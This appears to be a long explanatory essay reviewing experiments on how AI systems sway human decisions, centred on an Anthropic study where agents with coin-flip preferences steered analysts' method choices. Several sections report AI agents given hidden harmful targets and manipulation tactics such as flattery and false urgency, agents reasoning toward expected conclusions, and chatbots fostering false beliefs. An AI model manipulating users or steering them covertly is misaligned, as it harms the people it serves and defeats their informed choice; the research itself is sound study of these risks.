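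*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test with professionals of whether the order of human and AI judgements matters. It gave 70 doctors up to six written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first and could then revise it. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources such as medical reference sites, 82% when the AI's analysis came second and 85% when it came first.

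The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a difference of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% better (p = 0.026). Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI was more persuasive when it went first. If so, its influence helped the doctors, because the AI scored 87% on its own. If the AI had been worse than the doctors, seeing its analysis first might have lowered their scores.

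The order affected the AI as well. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI was then supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. The AI is less useful as a check if it repeats the doctor's diagnoses. Doctors could avoid this by giving the AI only the case at first, and showing it their own answers after it has given its diagnoses.

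## Professional analysts and an agent whose preference was set by a coin flip

The AI whose diagnoses the doctors saw first was usually right. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave professional analysts an AI agent whose opinions came from coin flips, and asked them to choose between reasonable options. If the analysts' choices followed the coin, the agent must have influenced them. The three researchers work for Anthropic, which makes the agent, and published their results on 27 October, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*.

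### The farming cooperative

All 50 analysts had experience in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with whether one thing causes another. They had to advise a fictional farming cooperative that ran an advisory programme for some of its members. The cooperative wanted to know whether the programme made farms more productive and whether to extend it to all members or end it. Its board set the threshold for success at a 3–4% rise in productivity.

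The analysts worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary language. They had to make four choices about method. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) reproduces a diagram from the study that lists the two options for each choice.

The analysts first had to choose whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost. Suppose the advisers tell farmers to use more fertiliser, which raises the harvest by 6% and costs by 5%. Yield per hectare rises by 6%, but yield per pound spent rises by only about 1%. A cooperative that is short of land might care more about yield per hectare, and one that is short of cash might care more about yield per pound.

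The second was how to compare farms. One method, levels adjustment, compares the results of farms inside and outside the programme after allowing for known differences between them, such as size. The other, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. If enrolled farms went from 5.0 to 5.5 tonnes per hectare while the others went from 4.6 to 4.9, the programme's estimated effect is 0.2 tonnes per hectare. This method cancels out any lasting advantage the enrolled farms had, even one that nobody measured, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. Levels adjustment doesn't need that assumption, but it misleads if something important, such as the farmers' skill, is missing from the data.

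The third choice was whether the assessment should cover the cooperative's full membership or only the enrolled farms. A board considering a rollout needs to know what the programme would do for everyone, but the evidence about enrolled farms is more direct because they have tried it.

Finally, the analysts had to decide how much each farm should count. The result describes the typical member if every farm counts equally. Weighting farms by production makes it describe the cooperative's total harvest instead, but a few large farms may then dominate the result.

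For each analyst, a separate coin flip for each choice decided which option the agent would favour, and another decided whether it would favour rolling out the programme or discontinuing it. The favoured option is the agent's lean. Because the flips were separate, an agent could favour a rollout and also favour methods that made the programme look bad.

The analysts did not know about the agent's assigned preference. The researchers told the agent to argue for its side without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

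### Why 86% and 72 points are the same result

On average, the analysts' choices of method matched the agent's preference 86% of the time. To judge how much the agent influenced them, we need to know how often their choices would have matched without its influence.

If the agents had no influence, analysts would match the agent's preference half the time, even if most of them preferred the same option. Suppose 80% would measure yield per hectare if left alone. The agent favours that option for half of the analysts, and 80% of them match. It favours yield per unit of cost for the other half, and 20% of them match, so the average is 50%. The agents therefore raised the match rate by 36 percentage points, to 86%.

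The researchers also report a gap of 72 points, which compares the two groups that the coin created. Call the options A and B. If 86% of analysts in each group followed their agent, then 86% chose A when the agent favoured A, and 14% chose A when it favoured B. The difference is 72 points. The two groups don't have to follow the agent equally often for this to work. If 96% chose A in the first group and 24% in the second, the match rate would be (96 + 76)/2, which is again 86%, and the gap would again be 72 points. With groups of equal size:

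gap between the groups = 2 × match rate − 100

The 72 points are twice the 36 points because they compare an agent that favours A with one that favours B, rather than with no influence. They are therefore not additional evidence of influence.

The gap means that at least 72 of every 100 choices would have gone the other way if the coin had landed on its other side.

Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the match rate for each choice, and the gaps follow from the formula.

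| Choice | Options | Matched the lean | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
| How much each farm counts | Equally or by production | 90% | 80 points |
| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment or difference-in-differences | 82% | 64 points |
| Which farms to cover | Full membership or enrolled farms | 81% | 62 points |

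The agent may have had less influence over the comparison method because more analysts probably already had an opinion about it, as it is a standard topic in causal inference. But the highest and lowest match rates differ by only five or six analysts out of 50, which could be chance.

### Analysts who had already stated a view

Some analysts said which option they preferred before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent then argued for the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them.

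The 6% is a rough estimate of how often analysts switch for other reasons. Because the coin decided whether the agent disagreed, the two sets of cases should be alike in other respects, so the agent's disagreement accounts for about 54 of the 60 percentage points.

Analysts followed the agent less often when they had already stated a preference. When the agent disagreed with them, they kept their own choice 40% of the time and switched to the agent's 60% of the time. When it agreed, they ended up with its option 94% of the time. Their average match rate was therefore 77%, compared with 86% overall. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, goes too far when it tells readers that it doesn't matter much whether they have stated a preference because they would probably switch to the AI's choice anyway.

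This doesn't prove that stating a view protects people, because analysts who volunteered an opinion may have been surer of it. To test this, the researchers would have had to ask a random half of the analysts for their opinion before the agent spoke.

### From the method to the recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the programme. With about 25 analysts in each group, the gap is four or five people. A rough calculation from these shares gives a 95% confidence interval of −9 to 45 points, so the effect may be zero. Even the top of that range is well below the 72-point average for the choices of method.

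Analysts could recommend a rollout, an end to the programme, or an extension. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports two tests that take the third option into account. The researchers' main analysis, which adjusts for some of the participants' characteristics, gives p = 0.069. Without the adjustment, p = 0.037. Both tests were one-sided, meaning the researchers tested only for an effect in the direction they expected. Two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values, putting them above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

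Herdağdelen and colleagues argue that the effect was weaker because analysts had their results by this stage and could compare them with the board's threshold. An analyst who has estimated that the programme raises productivity by 1% has little reason to recommend a rollout, whatever the agent's preference.

But the agent had already influenced how the analysts got those results. In the fertiliser example, an analyst who measures yield per hectare finds a 6% rise, above the board's threshold, while one who measures yield per unit of cost finds a rise of about 1%, below it. Weighting the farms differently can have the same effect. Suppose a cooperative has a large farm that grows 900 tonnes and a small one that grows 100, and the programme raises the large farm's yield by 1% and the small farm's by 9%. The average gain is 5% if the farms count equally, but 1.8% if they are weighted by production.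 Neither analyst has made a mistake, but one could justify recommending a rollout and the other ending the programme.

As Obozrevatel points out, the agent's earlier recommendations may have affected the calculations. An analyst could therefore reject the agent's final recommendation because of her own estimate, which the agent's earlier advice had led her to.

The 18-point difference between 54% and 36% measures only the effect of the agent arguing for a recommendation at the end. This weakens TecnoAndroid's suggestion that the 86% looks less dramatic given how little the agent affected the final decision.

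### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts explained their choices in writing. In these explanations, 77% of them repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the AI at all.

Both figures have innocent explanations. An analyst had to repeat the agent only once across several answers to count toward the 77%, and a specialist might have made some of the arguments without help, such as the well-known point that difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between groups. Prior knowledge can't explain the near-copies, though. As for the 15%, people explaining why they chose a method usually give their reasons without saying where they first heard them. TecnoAndroid notes that it isn't clear whether the analysts knew they were presenting the agent's reasoning as their own.

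Of those who answered the final questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent influenced these analysts about as much as those who gave it more of the credit. If people could sense how much an agent had influenced them, those who felt the recommendation was their own should have followed the agent less. But with about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

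The questionnaire also asked about the recommendation, which the agent directly influenced least. An analyst who compared her estimate with the threshold and drew her own conclusion had some reason to call the recommendation hers. The result would be more striking if analysts had claimed ownership of the four choices of method, which followed the agent far more closely.

Analysts who had followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others, so a reader couldn't tell from an analyst's confidence how much the agent had contributed. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI reveals only part of its influence.

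### The 11 analysts who worked alone

Of the 61 analysts who took part, 11 chose to work without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with an agent. Six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the other 50.

The people who used the agent were faster and made fewer errors, and the difference in errors (55% without it, 6% with it) is far too large to be due to chance. But the 11 who worked without AI had chosen to do so, and Mediafax reports that they had less experience on average, so they might have been slower and made more errors even with an agent. The researchers therefore warn against attributing the differences entirely to the AI.

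Random assignment would solve the problem. Anthropic is running a larger study that includes a randomised experiment in which some researchers get access to Claude Code. It has published the first part, a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, but not yet the experiment's results.

The main finding compares analysts whose agents had different leans, so it doesn't depend on the 11 who chose not to use one. But their choice does affect who the finding applies to. The other 50 were all willing to use an agent, and such people may also be more willing to take its advice. The 11 might have followed Claude Code less if the researchers had made them use it.

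### A strong lean in a single task

UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases*, which summarises an Al Jazeera report, mentions two limits that Anthropic itself pointed out. The study used only one task, and the researchers had configured the agents to favour particular options.

The second limit matters more for applying the 86% to ordinary work. Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately made the agents' preferences strong so that they could measure the effect. They expect an agent's influence could be weaker in everyday use, depending on the analyst's own views, how clear the task is and how the model behaves. An agent that lists two methods and asks which one to use would presumably influence people less than one that argues for its favourite. The 86% therefore measures what a determined but honest agent can do, not how often analysts adopt Claude Code's unaltered preferences.

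A dishonest agent might have influenced the analysts more. The agents in the study had to concede if the evidence was against their preferred option, which may be why some analysts chose the other one.

It's also hard to tell how much of the influence came from the agent's arguments. Claude Code can carry out an analysis as well as discuss it, so analysts with no strong opinion may have accepted its preferred method mainly because that was less work than insisting on the other one. A comparison with agents that stated a preference but gave no reasons would help separate these explanations.

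Anthropic was also studying its own product. The coin flips make it hard for the company's interests to distort the main comparison, but they offer less protection elsewhere, because the researchers still chose the task, wrote the agents' instructions and decided what counted as repeating an argument. It isn't obvious which result would suit the company better. A product that changes experts' decisions without their noticing sounds worrying, but in the study it also comes across as persuasive and is associated with faster work and fewer errors. An independent group could settle most of these doubts by repeating the experiment with another company's agent and a different task.

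### Is it a mistake to follow a good argument?

TecnoAndroid's main objection is that all of the options were defensible, and that people can follow a convincing and methodologically sound argument without giving up their intellectual independence.

This is correct for any one analyst. Someone who hears good reasons for measuring yield per hectare, and then does so, has not made an error. Nor is this overreliance, because the agents recommended nothing wrong. TecnoAndroid also describes related research that Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released in July. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. The AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. People who saw them said "I don't know" much less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the AI, and their confidence nearly doubled.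 The suggestions clearly left those people worse off, but nothing comparable happened to the analysts.

One could even argue that the coin flip did no harm. If two methods are equally good, an analyst loses nothing by letting the agent choose.

That argument is most convincing for analysts who had no preference. It is less convincing for those who had stated one and gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. They may have held their views loosely, or the agent may have raised a point they had missed. But if the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have argued for the other side, and most of the analysts' choices would have been different too.

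According to Obozrevatel, Herdağdelen and colleagues offer the explanation that experts often start an analysis with no settled opinion and form one as they work. If an agent argues for only one option then, an analyst may adopt its assumptions without giving the alternative enough attention. Turner similarly worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgment calls its author barely considered. The code and calculations may be correct, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

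### When many analysts use the same agent

The researchers answer the objection mainly by considering what happens when many experts rely on the same agent. In a passage that The Insider quotes, they warn that an AI's preferences may be arbitrary or conflict with people's interests, and that these preferences could influence important policy decisions and the direction of research even though nobody chose them.

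Suppose 100 teams evaluate similar farm programmes, and half of them would measure yield per hectare if they worked alone. Two teams picked at random would use different measures half the time, and anyone who compared their reports could see that the conclusion depends on the measure. If all 100 instead used an agent that favours yield per hectare, and 86% went along with it, two teams picked at random would use different measures only 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). No team would have made a mistake, but most would reach the same conclusion for the same arbitrary reason. Readers might think the teams had independently confirmed each other's findings.

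This argument also assumes that an agent without an assigned preference favours the same option for everyone. The trial can't show this, because the researchers gave each analyst's agent its own set of random leans, which in effect removed any shared preference.

Some evidence suggests that AI models do have shared preferences. The Algorithmic Bridge points out that chatbots asked to pick a number between 1 and 10 mostly pick 7, and that they nearly always give blue as their favourite colour. But neither question involves weighing evidence, so the answers are a poor guide to how an agent would choose a statistical method.

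The experiments in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) are closer to the analysts' work. Agents analysed medical data to test whether an exposure increased the incidence of a disease. The evidence was the same each time, but the researchers changed what the exposure was said to be. The agents concluded that it was harmful in every run when it was alcohol, which they would already expect to be harmful, but in only 12% of runs when it was something they would not expect to be harmful. No one had told them which side to take, and they apparently used their freedom in how to analyse the data to reach the conclusion they expected.

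*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) is more reassuring. It compared human research teams with repeated runs of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on a question about immigration. In some runs, the prompt expressed an anti-immigration belief, which changed Claude Code's methods. For example, it included more countries and used one common type of regression 24 percentage points less often. But the average estimates hardly moved, going from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The paper describes the agents' methods as diverse and their results as consistent.

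The two papers don't necessarily conflict. In the immigration data, an agent could apparently vary its method a good deal without changing the answer, but the choices in the farm and medical tasks did affect the answer. A shared preference is therefore probably most dangerous where reasonable methods give different results, which is also where readers most need to see results from more than one method.

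The effect of a shared preference also depends on how many researchers use agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more* reports that 39% of economists in Anthropic's survey used coding agents, but only 4% of education researchers did. Among those who used them, 97% used them to write code for data analysis. A shared preference could already affect a good deal of economics, but probably little education research. Anthropic's own report on the survey raises the concern that AI's analytical choices could affect how we understand the economy and society.

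### Making the choices explicit

In the medical experiments, the researchers also tested whether clearer instructions could reduce an agent's freedom. In one version, they told the agents that they wanted the total causal effect of the exposure on the disease. In another, they added that follow-up visits and medication use were recorded after the exposure, which matters because adjusting for something the exposure caused can hide part of its effect. Among runs in which the agent did not expect harm, the share that found it rose from 12% to 28% with the first instruction and to 46% with both. The alcohol runs stayed at 100%, so clearer instructions narrowed the gap but did not close it.

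The farming cooperative's board could have done something similar by stating in advance that it cared about yield per hectare across the full membership. That would have settled two of the four choices before the agent could argue about them. But a client often doesn't know which choices will matter, and hires an analyst partly to find out.

Turner suggests addressing this in the agent's standing instructions, a file that a coding agent reads before it starts work. The instructions can require the agent to point out each judgment call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. He adds that before analysts put their names to the work, they should be able to say how the alternatives would change their conclusions. In the farm task, an agent with such instructions would have had to make the case for both measures of productivity. Nobody has yet tested whether analysts would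 then choose more independently or still pick whichever option the agent seemed to prefer.

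## Why people do not notice the influence

Few of the analysts who repeated an agent's arguments mentioned the agent, but it isn't clear what they had failed to notice. A person influenced by a machine may not notice that an AI is present, that it has an aim, that her choice has changed, or where her reasons came from.

People can fail to notice an AI assistant's influence in several ways, and each needs its own experiment because it can happen without the others. Suppose someone books a hotel through a chat window on a travel site. She may think the assistant is a person. She may know it is a program but not that the site earns more from some hotels than others. Even if she knows that, she may believe she would have picked the same hotel without the assistant. A month later, she may tell a friend that the neighbourhood is quiet at night, forgetting that the assistant told her so.

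### Teammates called Kevin, Stuart and Bob

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice that an AI is present. They put 905 people in online teams of three. Some teams had one or two AI members, but the researchers did not tell the participants this. Each team spent ten minutes discussing one of three tasks by text chat: ranking salvaged items after a plane crash in the snow, deciding whom a self-driving car should protect, or inventing a film plot. Every member, human or AI, appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

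The AI members wrote casually and made occasional mistakes. About every 25 seconds, each had a 50% chance of posting, which made their timing irregular, like a person's. Those with a supportive persona encouraged the others and looked for agreement, while those with a contrarian persona questioned assumptions and disagreed.

Afterwards, participants judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or said they weren't sure. They correctly identified 30.8% of the AIs but also mistook 27.6% of the humans for AIs. Someone who labelled 30% of teammates "AI" at random would have done almost as well.

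Contrarian AI teammates nevertheless lowered participants' ratings of their team's psychological safety, meaning how safe they felt to speak up, take risks and make mistakes. People with one human and one contrarian AI teammate rated it 0.67 standard deviations lower than people in all-human teams did, a drop that would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 25th percentile. With two contrarian AIs, the drop was 0.88 standard deviations. Supportive AIs made no clear difference.

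Two raters who did not know which teams included AIs also scored the quality of the discussions. One contrarian AI lowered the score by 0.86 standard deviations and one supportive AI raised it by 0.59, but teams with two AIs of the same kind did not clearly differ from all-human teams. The reported degrees of freedom, which reflect how much data is behind each figure, are about what a single task would give. The effects may be different in the other two tasks, although the paper presents its results as general.

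Yan and colleagues also found that the contrarian AIs used less positive language than the supportive ones, which explained part of their effect on discussion quality. Wording explained little of their effect on psychological safety, so people may have reacted to something else, such as the timing of replies.

### Did it matter who spotted the AI?

The effects could have come entirely from the minority who recognised the AI. To check this, Yan and colleagues gave each participant a detection score, which was roughly:

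detection score = share of AI teammates identified + share of human teammates identified − 1

Someone with one AI and one human teammate who calls both of them human gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and so does someone who calls both of them AI. Only a person who can tell them apart gets a positive score. (The researchers adjusted the shares slightly so that they could also calculate a score for teams without an AI or with only one human.)

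The researchers then added people's scores for spotting AIs to their statistical models, which in effect compared people who were about equally good at it but had different kinds of teammate. The main effects of the personas remained. The effect on discussion quality showed no sign of changing as the score rose (p = 0.78). The effect on psychological safety did change (p = 0.003), although people felt safer with supportive AIs than with contrarian ones whatever their score.

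The personas therefore had an effect whether or not people detected the AI, but detection was related to how safe people felt. The detection score is also crude because each participant judged only two teammates, so one lucky guess changed it a lot. Adjusting for the score therefore can't fully remove the effect of real detection.

A rough calculation supports the main conclusion without using the score. If only the 31% who identified an AI had felt less safe, their ratings would have had to drop by more than two standard deviations to lower the average by 0.67. It is hard to believe that a ten-minute chat had such a large effect.

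Participants did not realise that Kevin was an AI, but their low ratings of psychological safety suggest they noticed that Kevin kept disagreeing with them. A person who argued as much might have had the same effect, but no team included someone instructed to do so. Yan and colleagues compare their result to the bias blind spot, people's tendency to recognise biases in others more readily than in themselves. They did not test for this, because they did not ask participants how much any teammate had influenced them.

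### An adviser with a hidden aim

In the experiment reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the 233 participants knew they were talking to an AI but did not know its objective. Of these, 116 considered purchases involving a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The other 117 considered how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work.

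Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the purchase scenarios, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget and one whose subscription made it expensive in the long run. For the emotional problems, they were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

Participants rated every option out of 10, chatted with the AI for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. All the agents ran on GPT-4o but had different instructions. The neutral agent was told to help the user. The manipulative agent had one of the harmful options as a secret target. It was told it would earn 100 points for steering the user to the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The strategy-equipped agent had the same incentives and a list of 11 manipulation tactics, including flattery, false urgency and making users doubt their own judgment.

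| Agent | Purchases: shifted to a harmful option | Purchases: shifted to the good option | Emotional problems: shifted to a harmful option | Emotional problems: shifted to the good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Strategy-equipped | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The percentages are shares of decisions, and the remaining decisions did not change. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the purchases.)

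The researchers assigned people to the agents at random, so the hidden aim accounts for about 30 percentage points of the rate of harmful shifts in both kinds of scenario. A switch from one harmful option to another also counted as a harmful shift, so not everyone who shifted gave up a good choice.

The ratings moved in the same direction. For purchases, the average rating of the manipulative agent's secret target rose from 5.5 to 7.0, while the good option's rating fell from 6.4 to 5.8. With the neutral agent, the same target barely moved, from 5.5 to 5.7, and the good option rose from 6.2 to 7.2. The list of tactics had no clear effect on people's choices.

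Sabour and colleagues compared these percentages as if each person's three decisions came from three different people, which exaggerates the statistical certainty. But a separate analysis that allowed for this also found large effects. A bigger limitation is that the products were imaginary and nobody spent any money. People might be harder to sway when they have to pay.

Most participants thought well of the manipulative agents. In the purchase scenarios, 87% called the manipulative agent helpful and 79% called the strategy-equipped agent helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent. For the emotional problems, the figures were 86%, 76% and 87%, respectively. People also gave all three agents similar scores for how sound, informative and personalised they were.

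Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the agents' intentions. That is probably true of most of them, but calling an agent helpful is weak evidence of being unaware, since a customer can find a salesman helpful while knowing that he works on commission.

Some participants became suspicious without being asked about ulterior motives. In general comments on the purchase scenarios, five of the 38 people with the manipulative agent mentioned signs of influence, as did 11 of the 38 with the strategy-equipped agent and none of the 40 with the neutral agent. Suspicion was rarer overall in the emotional scenarios, where the counts were three of 37, four of 41 and one of 39, respectively. Others may have noticed the influence but not written about it. The strategies may have made the agent's influence easier to notice without making the agent more persuasive, although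 the difference between five people and 11 could be chance.

### The choice nobody sees

It is hard for people to notice that a machine has changed their choice, because they never see what they would have chosen alone. Researchers estimate that from a comparison group, but one person making one decision has no such group.

People who form an opinion before hearing the machine's can compare it with their later opinion, but they can misremember what they first thought. In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), George Goethals and Richard Reckman had high school students discuss the busing of pupils to integrate schools. A person secretly working with the researchers argued against the students' views. Many students changed their minds, then remembered their original opinions as closer to their new ones than they had been.

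The persuader in that experiment was human. Sabour and colleagues had everyone's first ratings, so they could have run a similar test with an AI, but they did not ask participants to recall those ratings.

In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) compared how persuasive people thought a robot was with how often they complied with it. They connected Pepper, the humanoid robot from the Toronto experiment, to a language model so it could talk freely. Twelve people each divided 100 Swiss francs between three fictional charities, 20 school lessons between five subjects and 400 grams of food between five types of ingredient. After each division, Pepper argued for giving more to whichever option had received least. Its requests were modest, such as moving 10 francs.

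People complied in 22 of 36 attempts, or 61%. On average, they rated Pepper's persuasiveness at 4.67 on a seven-point scale, a little above the midpoint.

The two figures are on different scales, so they can't show whether people underestimated the robot. They did rise and fall together:

| Task | Complied | Rated persuasiveness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Meal | 9 of 12 | 5.42 |
| School lessons | 7 of 12 | 4.58 |
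| Charities | 6 of 12 | 4.00 |

This suggests that people had some idea of when the robot was influencing them. The best evidence against this comes from one participant, who said Pepper was not persuasive because the conversation felt "too robot-like", but who complied all three times. Vonschallen and colleagues think this might show a gap between how persuasive the robot seemed and how persuasive it was. But she may have complied just to be polite, since she was only moving a few imaginary francs.

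The study also had no group that divided the resources twice without hearing from the robot. Because Pepper always backed the option with the smallest share, some of those shares might have grown on a second attempt anyway, through regression toward the mean.

Pepper misheard at least part of 92 of the 234 things the participants said to it, but in most of these cases its reply still made sense and they didn't notice.

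### Reasons that come to hand

Even people who know that they changed their minds may be wrong about why. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often cannot observe what caused their choices, so they offer causes that seem plausible. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

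Something similar may have happened when students did more for the short service table than for the tall one but never mentioned its height. The parallel is loose, because the effect of height was uncertain and each student met only one robot, so they could not have known that height might matter.

When an AI argues for an option, it gives a person reasons she can later repeat to explain her choice. The reasons may be good, and they may even be what persuaded her. She would be mistaken only if she thought she had come up with them herself or would have reached the same conclusion without hearing them.

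Researchers have tested this explanation less directly with AI. They could randomly vary something that should not matter, such as which option an AI describes first, and ask people why they chose what they did. If the order changed people's choices but nobody mentioned it, the result would match that of the stockings study.

### Forgetting who had the idea

People can also remember an idea but forget where they got it. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy tested this in *Cryptomnesia* (1989). People took turns naming examples of a category, such as musical instruments. Later, they tried to recall their own examples and to think of new ones. In both tasks, they sometimes gave someone else's examples, even though the researchers had told them not to.

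In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues had participants come up with ideas and develop them, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the participants tried to remember whether AI had been involved. They were less accurate when they had used AI, especially when it had helped with only the idea or only its development.

This result may apply to office work, where a person and an AI often write a document together. But the chatbot was not trying to persuade anyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether people forget the source of an argument that changed their minds. Forgetting also cannot explain why people leave an AI out of an explanation they write minutes later.

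### A week of conversations with Claude

In the experiments above, researchers chose the topics and the AI's instructions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations, and the researchers worked from summaries.

They looked for three risks: that a conversation could give the user false beliefs, that the user was handing moral judgments over to the AI, and that the user was letting it make personal decisions. Severe cases of the first kind, in which Claude might confirm a delusion about a government plot or supply invented information, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

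About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle involved at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day that carried a severe risk of false beliefs.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, separately from risk. They found signs that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never go back to tell it.

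The figures do not isolate Claude's influence, though, because users often arrived with a belief and asked Claude to confirm it, and some of them might have acted on it anyway. The classifications are also approximate. The researchers found that the AI's ratings on a four-level severity scale were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but by this measure the two agree even if one rates a case moderate and the other rates it severe.

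Sharma and colleagues studied how users felt about such conversations in a different sample of more than 500,000, which users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief.

People who knew that a chatbot had misled them would presumably not give it a thumbs up, so many of these users probably hadn't noticed. But some may have wanted the chatbot to agree with them or make a decision for them. The ratings don't show whether they would have liked a more cautious answer less, because they never saw one. Users who rate conversations may also not be typical of all users.

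### When people object

Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. This result is partly circular, because the classifier identified those cases by expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

The regret is still evidence that some people notice the influence. In about 50 of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues summarise, users had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted or helped write. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Often the message had led to a rejection or a worse argument, which gave them an obvious reason to reconsider.

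Bad consequences did not always have this effect. In another group of about 50 cases, users came to believe in conspiracies or hidden surveillance, and some lost money or damaged relationships as a result. Most of them kept these beliefs.

People also object to machines more mildly. Some trainees complained about their coach's feedback, and several of Pepper's users found its arguments too generic. One said, "With common sense, I could have figured that out on my own."

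It is less clear whether noticing a machine's faults or motives helps people resist it. The participant who found Pepper unpersuasive complied every time, and Sabour and colleagues do not report whether people who suspected their agent of an ulterior motive made better choices than the rest. Even if the suspicious participants did choose better, they might have been more careful to begin with. Researchers could test whether suspicion itself helps by warning a random half of participants that the agent has a hidden aim, then comparing the two halves' choices.

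## When following helps, when it harms, and what changes the balance

People can benefit from a machine's influence without noticing it. Whether they benefit depends on how often the machine is right and how much its advice changes their answers when it is right and when it is wrong.

Take an example with invented numbers. A person working alone answers 70% of questions correctly. After correct advice she is right 95% of the time, and after wrong advice 40% of the time. If a is the share of the machine's advice that is correct, then:

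accuracy with advice = 0.95a + 0.40(1 − a) = 0.40 + 0.55a

With a machine that is right 80% of the time, she scores 84%. With one that is right half the time, she scores 67.5% and would do better without it. She breaks even when the machine is right roughly 55% of the time. The break-even point is above 50% because wrong advice lowers her score by 30 percentage points, while correct advice raises it by only 25.

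She could also copy the machine every time and be right as often as it is. Using her own judgment makes her right more often than that only if the machine is right less than about 89% of the time. Above that, she rejects good advice more often than bad.

The formula assumes that she would do equally well alone on the questions the machine gets right and on those it gets wrong. But people and machines often do badly on the same questions. Bad advice then does less harm, because she might have been wrong anyway.

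### Eight questions about circuits

In *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025), a robot gave the same people both good and bad advice. Forty Swedish secondary school students each sat with a talking robot head and judged whether eight statements about electric circuits, a topic they had covered in class, were true or false. For each statement, the student chose an answer, the robot gave its own answer with four arguments for it, and the student then made a final choice. The robot argued for the right answer on six statements and the wrong one on two. Students got no feedback during the task.

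Participants switched to the robot's answer in 117 of the 139 cases where they disagreed with it. They did so in 83 of the 94 cases where the robot was right and 34 of the 45 where it was wrong.

| Robot's answer | Students right before it spoke | Students right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right (240 answers) | 61% | 95% |
| Wrong (80 answers) | 56% | 14% |
| All (320 answers) | 60% | 75% |

Each piece of bad advice hurt more than a piece of good advice helped, but the robot gave three times as much good advice as bad advice. The break-even point is again about 55% when calculated with these figures instead of the invented ones.

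However, the students did no better by using their own judgment than they would have by copying the robot every time. Either way, their final score would have been 75%. They rejected its answer 22 times, 11 times when it was wrong and 11 times when it was right.

Switching was often reasonable. Guessing would have got half of the questions right, and first answers were right only 60% of the time, so many of them were probably guesses. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by listening to an argument. But the researchers chose the two questions for the wrong advice because students had found them easy in an earlier test, so some students must have given up answers they had good reasons for. The stronger students switched about as often as the weaker ones.

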